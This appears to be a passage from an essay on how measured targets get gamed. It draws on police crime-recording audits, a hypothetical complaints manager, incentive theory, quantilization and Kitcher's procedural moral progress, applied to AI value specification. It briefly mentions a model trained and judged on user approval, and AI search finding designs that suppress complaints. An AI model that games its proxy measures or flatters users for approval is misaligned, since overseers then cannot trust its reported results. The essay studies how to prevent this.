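The inspectorate, now HMICFRS, has repeated its audits. HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?*, published in August 2025, gives these estimates of the share of reported crime that forces recorded:

| Inspections | All crime | Violent crime | Sexual offences |
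|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 80.5% | 66.9% | 74.2% |
| 2016–20 | 89.7% | 86.8% | 93.6% |
| 2021–22 | 92.9% | 90.0% | 96.2% |
| 2023–25 | 94.8% | 93.6% | 95.9% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. In 2023 the Home Office changed the rules so that when a victim reports stalking or harassment along with another offence by the same person, the police usually record only one crime. HMICFRS still thinks the higher figures largely reflect real improvement, but it estimates that forces failed to record about 285,000 crimes in the year to March 2025.

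Better recording raises the crime figures even if crime stays the same. Suppose people report 1,000 violent crimes every year. The police would record 669 of them at the 2014 rate and 936 at the latest rate, a rise of 40%. Full Fact's *Are unreliable police crime statistics concealing rising crime?* quotes Dilnot's prediction to Parliament that proper audits and better recording would quite likely increase recorded crime.

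Recorded crime rose by about 43%, from 3.7 million offences in the year to March 2014 (NPCC, *Crime statistics show that the police are committed to cutting crime*, 2014) to 5.3 million in the year to March 2025, though the two totals may not cover the same offences. If the number of reports had stayed constant, the improvement in recording would explain a rise of about 18%. Changes in the rules, more willingness to report and real increases in some crimes could all have contributed to the rest. Meanwhile, the survey showed crimes against individuals generally falling over the decade to 2024, according to Neighbourhood Watch, although fraud and theft rose in the final year.

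Paying chief constables to reduce recorded crime would have penalised Cleveland Police for recording crime more accurately. The share of reported crimes that the force recorded rose from 83.4% to 96.4% in a few years. If people reported as many crimes as before, that alone raised its recorded crime total by about 16%.

### A second measure

An independent measure is a second measurement of the same problem, taken by people who gain nothing from the result. In the earlier example, a manager had to cut complaints from 450 to 270. The table adds what a confidential survey and an audit of the files would find in each case.

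| What happened | Counted complaints | Survey: people with a grievance | Survey: share of them who complained | Audit: share of complaints counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 450 | 1,000 | 50% | 90% |
| The manager solved 400 grievances | 270 | 600 | 50% | 90% |
| She discouraged complaints | 270 | 1,000 | 30% | 90% |
| She relabelled complaints as "feedback" | 270 | 1,000 | 50% | 54% |
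| 400 people stopped minding | 270 | 600 | 50% | 90% |

The survey shows whether grievances were solved or people were discouraged from complaining. The audit doesn't show this, because staff process the remaining complaints properly in both cases, but it does reveal the relabelling. Neither check helps when people have stopped minding, so somebody would also have to examine the conditions directly, for instance by reading the posts that moderators remove.

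The survey needn't be very large. In a forum of 10,000 members, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 100 people with a grievance if the manager has solved none and about 60 if she has solved 400. Chance would usually change either number by less than 20. But the sample has to include people who have left the forum.

People may not tell an interviewer about a rape, so even the Crime Survey probably misses some sexual offences. List experiments can protect people who are afraid to answer, but their estimates are much less precise than those from direct questions. Surveys also need checking. In May 2024 the Crime Survey lacked accreditation because of concerns about its quality, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR publishes report on the quality of police recorded crime statistics*.

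Keeping the measure out of incentives is hard, because a survey is useless unless it affects someone's decisions. If the manager can lose her job over a bad result, she gains from a good one. It helps if she can't find out who is in the sample. Similarly, a developer could ask people about quarrels in which a model had given advice, and never use the answers as a training signal. OpenAI had no such separation in April 2025, when it used users' approval both to train GPT-4o and to judge the result.

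### Opening the closed files

Random audits work because staff can't predict which files an auditor will open, but she has to sample from the original messages rather than the counted complaints. After the manager relabels complaints, staff count only 270 of the 500 people who complained. If the auditor draws 100 of the 500 original messages, about 46 will be missing from the count, compared with 10 before the relabelling. If she draws only from the 270 counted complaints, she will find none missing.

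HMICFRS inspectors therefore go back to the original contact and listen to phone calls from the public. They also examined files that forces had closed as "antisocial behaviour personal" and found that forces had recorded only 51.9% of the crimes in them. Half of the unrecorded crimes were harassment. This suggests that the overall figure of 94.8% may be somewhat too high, since it rests mainly on records in which inspectors expected to find a crime. HMIC had warned in 2014 that files on antisocial behaviour might contain more missed crimes.

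The Office for Statistics Regulation's *What we found*, from May 2024, calls the return of regular outside audits a key driver of the improvement. All nine forces the regulator spoke to agreed, and several had overhauled their procedures after an inspection. This is decent evidence, although nine forces is a small sample. Forces were also moving away from targets, so it is unclear exactly how much the audits contributed.

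The effect can also fade between inspections, which happen roughly every three to five years. Sussex Police recorded 94.6% of reported crime in 2016 but only 85.6% in the 2021–22 inspections. HMICFRS's *Hertfordshire Constabulary* (2025) reports that the force's rate was down to 82.6% when inspectors raised a concern, which they closed in July 2025. Small, more frequent audits would probably catch these declines sooner.

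### Making it safer to complain

Protected channels help address the silence of people who never complain, which auditors can't see. A channel may be anonymous, or an outsider may hold the names and pass on only the substance of each complaint. Either arrangement should raise the reporting rate by making retaliation harder.

Opening such a channel also tests for suppression. Suppose the manager's superiors remove the long form and the login she introduced. The number of complaints should return from 270 to 450 if she had only discouraged them, but stay at about 270 if she had solved 400 grievances. A rise would be strong evidence of suppression, while no rise would be weaker evidence of success, because people who have learned that complaining is pointless may not start again just because the form is shorter.

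Anonymous complaints are hard to verify. HMIC's online survey of police officers and staff produced many allegations about manipulated crime records, but nobody provided firm evidence, even when inspectors approached people who had said it was going on. The allegations may have been false, or the people who made them may have been afraid to say more. An outsider who knows who complained can at least ask for a document or a date.

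Anonymity may also fail in small groups. If only one family in a village has lost its land, the official who took it will know who complained. A channel that asks for no names is open to invented complaints, so it works better for deciding where to investigate than for measuring how common a problem is.

### Measures that fail in opposite directions

Another approach is to combine measures so that the easiest way to cheat on one shows up in another. The police inspections show what happens without this. Inspectors look for crimes that forces recorded unnecessarily, but these don't affect a force's grade. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation, one force started "recording everything" after a poor grade. HMICFRS found that 379 of 16,257 recorded crimes, or 2.3%, shouldn't have been recorded, and some forces had over-recorded by up to 5%.

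In an invented example, a force receives 1,000 reports, of which 800 describe crimes:

| Approach | Crimes recorded | Other incidents recorded as crimes | Share of crimes recorded | Share of records that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful recording | 760 of 800 | 20 of 200 | 95% | 2.6% |
| Recording everything | 800 of 800 | 200 of 200 | 100% | 20% |

A police force judged only by the share of crimes it records does best by recording everything. Judging it by its mistaken records as well would remove that incentive. For a complaints office, a natural pair of measures would be the number of complaints and the share of surveyed users who say they would feel safe complaining. Intimidation lowers the number of complaints, but it should also lower the share of users who say they would feel safe.

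A police force could still do well on both measures by not logging awkward calls, since those calls would never reach the 1,000 reports. Adding the measures together can also hide a loss on one behind a gain on the other. The weights then matter a great deal, since an unrecorded rape is far worse than a duplicate record of a broken window. It seems better to set a separate minimum for each measure and investigate when they diverge.

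### Weaker incentives

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs that combine several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. They showed that a flat salary can be better than a bonus even if the employer measures one of the tasks perfectly.

Suppose a forum moderator is happy to work 30 hours a week for a salary and doesn't mind how she divides her time. Her employer asks her to spend 15 hours answering complaints and 15 finding out why people have stopped posting. Both tasks are essential, so let the value of her work be the hours on one times the hours on the other, or 15 × 15 = 225. The employer then offers a bonus for each complaint she answers. She now works four more hours a week but spends all 34 on complaints, so the value falls to 34 × 0 = 0.

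The result depends on the moderator doing some useful work without a bonus. If she would do nothing without one, a salary alone would be worthless and a bonus could help, as scoring seems to have done with Beijing's hotline. A bonus would also do less damage if she cared about the people who had left, because she would give up some of the money to look for them.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggest splitting the job, so that an employer pays one person by results for the measurable work and pays another a salary for the rest. Police forces have made a similar split between the staff who record crimes and those who monitor performance, which one force called a "sterile corridor". This removes the most direct temptation to distort the records, although chief constables still answer for both teams.

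### Limits on the search

Weaker incentives reduce how hard people try to move a number. An organisation can also limit how widely people, or an AI system, search for ways to move it. In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed one such limit, called quantilization. The system picks at random from, say, the top-scoring tenth of a set of ordinary options, rather than always choosing the option with the highest score.

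Suppose a team has 1,000 designs for a complaint page. Two have a fault that deletes any message longer than a sentence, and these produce the fewest complaints. A system that minimises complaints will choose one of the two. A system that picks at random from the best 100 designs has a 2% chance of choosing one, ten times the chance if it picked from all 1,000. Taylor proved that picking at random from the best tenth, rather than from all the designs, can never raise the expected harm by more than this factor of ten.

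The system usually misses the best honest design as well. The method helps little when suppression is common. If 80 of the best 100 designs work by discouraging people from complaining, a random choice among them will probably do the same. Limiting the search protects mainly against rare and extreme failures, so the team would still need to survey the people who didn't complain.

### Judging the process

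Kitcher's own answer relies on a process, not a score. His book *Moral Progress* (2021) sets out 11 principles, which Kellogg (2022), in *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, lists in a review. In outline, they work like this:

1. Somebody resents something that the accepted moral rules permit. This is enough to raise a question.
2. Representatives of the group's different perspectives, well informed and disposed to sympathise with the challengers, consider which questions are urgent.
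3. People look for a solution in a conversation that represents everyone with a stake, relies on the best available information, and is mutually engaged, meaning that participants take one another's concerns seriously.
4. A change is justified if such a conversation would endorse it, and progressive if it would survive an indefinite series of further justified changes.

The number of complaints hardly matters to Kitcher's test. If it falls from 450 to 270, the questions raised by the remaining complaints are still open. The people who gave up complaining also still have a stake, so a conversation that leaves them out fails the test whatever the count.

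Nobody can observe what an ideal conversation would endorse. A developer can only hold an actual conversation and treat the result as evidence, so the result is another proxy. A conversation has an advantage over a count or a survey because participants can object that the developer is asking the wrong question. Kitcher accepted in his 2012 replies that his earlier account neglected reasoning, and that an ideal conversation should include rules about when people have to justify their proposals. Such rules would stop a developer from simply hearing an objection and moving on.

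In her work on the abolition of slavery, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that power biases people's moral judgement in their own favour, and that argument alone did little to correct slaveholding societies. Correction, she says, depended on contention, in which people press claims against those who wrong them, through means ranging from petitions and testimony to open resistance. Tens of thousands of enslaved people rose up in Jamaica at the end of 1831, and Parliament passed an abolition act in 1833. Anyone who measured progress by a fall in conflict would have counted the uprising as a setback.

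Planters also petitioned and lobbied, and they had far more money, so the amount of contention on each side is a poor guide to who is right. Anderson's argument is a reason to pay particular attention to people with little power, since the powerful are unlikely to notice their mistakes on their own.

One commentator in Kitcher's book describes much moral progress as a history of power instead of conversation. Kitcher had already granted much of this, and he offers conversation as a more reliable method for the future. Kellogg thinks both accounts miss how preferences and habits change during a long conflict. He cites assisted dying in the United States, where Dr Jack Kevorkian's 1999 conviction helped move debate beyond the choice between calling it suicide or homicide. If Kellogg is right, a developer who holds one meeting about a disputed passage may learn little about what people will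 accept after years of arguing over it.

Leibo and colleagues call for decentralised feedback that resists manipulation, with several bodies sharing authority. The benefit depends on how independent the bodies are. Suppose each of five bodies has a 30% chance of being wrong because of manipulation. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong only about 16% of the time. If all five rely on the same list of comments, one forged batch can mislead them all, and the chance of a wrong majority remains 30%.

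### Can participation be faked?

All of this can be at least partly faked. A developer could invite only the members of a minority who already agree with it, or hold the meeting when most of the minority are at work. It could also define who has a stake so narrowly that likely objectors don't qualify. Contention can be faked too, since a company can pay for protesters as easily as for comments.

Kitcher could reply that a meeting of hand-picked guests isn't the inclusive conversation he described, so it doesn't count against his standard. That is correct, but someone still has to tell such a meeting from an inclusive one. The earlier checks can help, because they work on meetings as well as complaint counts. Organisers can choose participants by lottery from everyone affected, including former users, and pay for their time. An outsider can later ask participants in private whether the published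 summary reflects what they said, and ask those who declined why they did.

Some of Kitcher's conditions are easier to check than others. An auditor can compare the list of participants with the people affected, and can test whether participants knew the relevant facts. Sympathy is much harder to verify. As a rough test, the auditor could ask each side to describe the other's complaint until the other side accepts the description. A skilled negotiator could pass this test without caring, but she would at least have understood the complaint.

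Another check is what participants can change. If a developer has held ten consultations and never altered a draft, the consultations were probably for show. A stronger safeguard would let a small number of participants force a review that the developer can't cancel. People with trivial objections might use it too, which is a reason to have a separate panel decide what is urgent.

These suggestions need testing. In *Normative Ethics after Pragmatic Naturalism*, Sager (2014) argues that pragmatists should use empirical research on participatory democracy to find out which mechanisms help with deep moral conflicts. Researchers could give the same draft of a value specification to panels run in different ways and compare how many real problems each panel finds.

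### Does a fair process bring morality back in?

Even if participation is genuine, critics can ask why everyone affected should have a say and why others should listen to them with sympathy. These look like moral requirements, but the pragmatist's account was supposed to avoid relying on moral facts.

*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) develops this criticism using a distinction from the philosopher John Rawls. A criminal trial is a means to the right verdict, which depends on whether the defendant did it, so even a well-run trial can get it wrong. But after a series of fair bets, whatever the gamblers end up with is fair, because no separate standard exists for who should have won. On the paper's reading, Kitcher treats moral progress like the bets, so that a change is progressive solely because the right procedure produces it.

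Kitcher discusses women who accept that certain ways of life aren't for them, a condition he calls false consciousness. His principles require societies to review such restrictions periodically, even if nobody challenges them. But if problems enter his procedure only through complaints, it is unclear what makes the review obligatory. The paper argues that Kitcher must either give up the obligation or appeal to a moral standard outside the procedure. It also argues that there are good reasons to give up the obligation, since people almost always discover that something is morally wrong by being told.

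A simpler defence of the review is that silence is ambiguous. Police inspectors open closed files without waiting for victims to complain, because they want to know whether the records are right. They need no theory of moral progress to justify this. Likewise, anyone who wants to know whether a rule works has a reason to look into a silence that may come from fear or ignorance. This defence doesn't cover a society in which everyone understands the alternatives, could freely choose them, and still accepts the restriction, but it is much less clear that such a society has a problem.

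The requirement to include everyone is harder to defend by appealing only to the need for accurate information. Anyone who wants to know whether a rule has relieved a problem does need to hear from the people who have it. But a landlord could survey his tenants accurately, learn that the heating fails every night, and do nothing. The claim that their cold flats should count in his decision also requires a moral commitment.

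Pragmatists have replies to this. Kitcher uses Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea using the planks they are standing on. He asks whether giving priority to responsiveness fits people's existing commitments better than the alternatives do. Leibo and colleagues similarly describe procedural norms as principles that people defend for practical reasons within particular political systems, to protect pluralism and keep coexistence from breaking down. They don't regard these norms as timeless values.

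These replies seem to answer the charge that pragmatists have assumed moral facts without admitting it. They don't show that the process is morally neutral, and it would be better not to claim that it is. A developer that adopts Kitcher's conditions has decided that the people affected by its model matter, and it can say so openly. The drawback is clear in the case of a slave owner, who may know every relevant fact and still deny that the people he owns should have a say. A pragmatist can oppose him and help them resist, but can't tell him that he has overlooked a moral fact.
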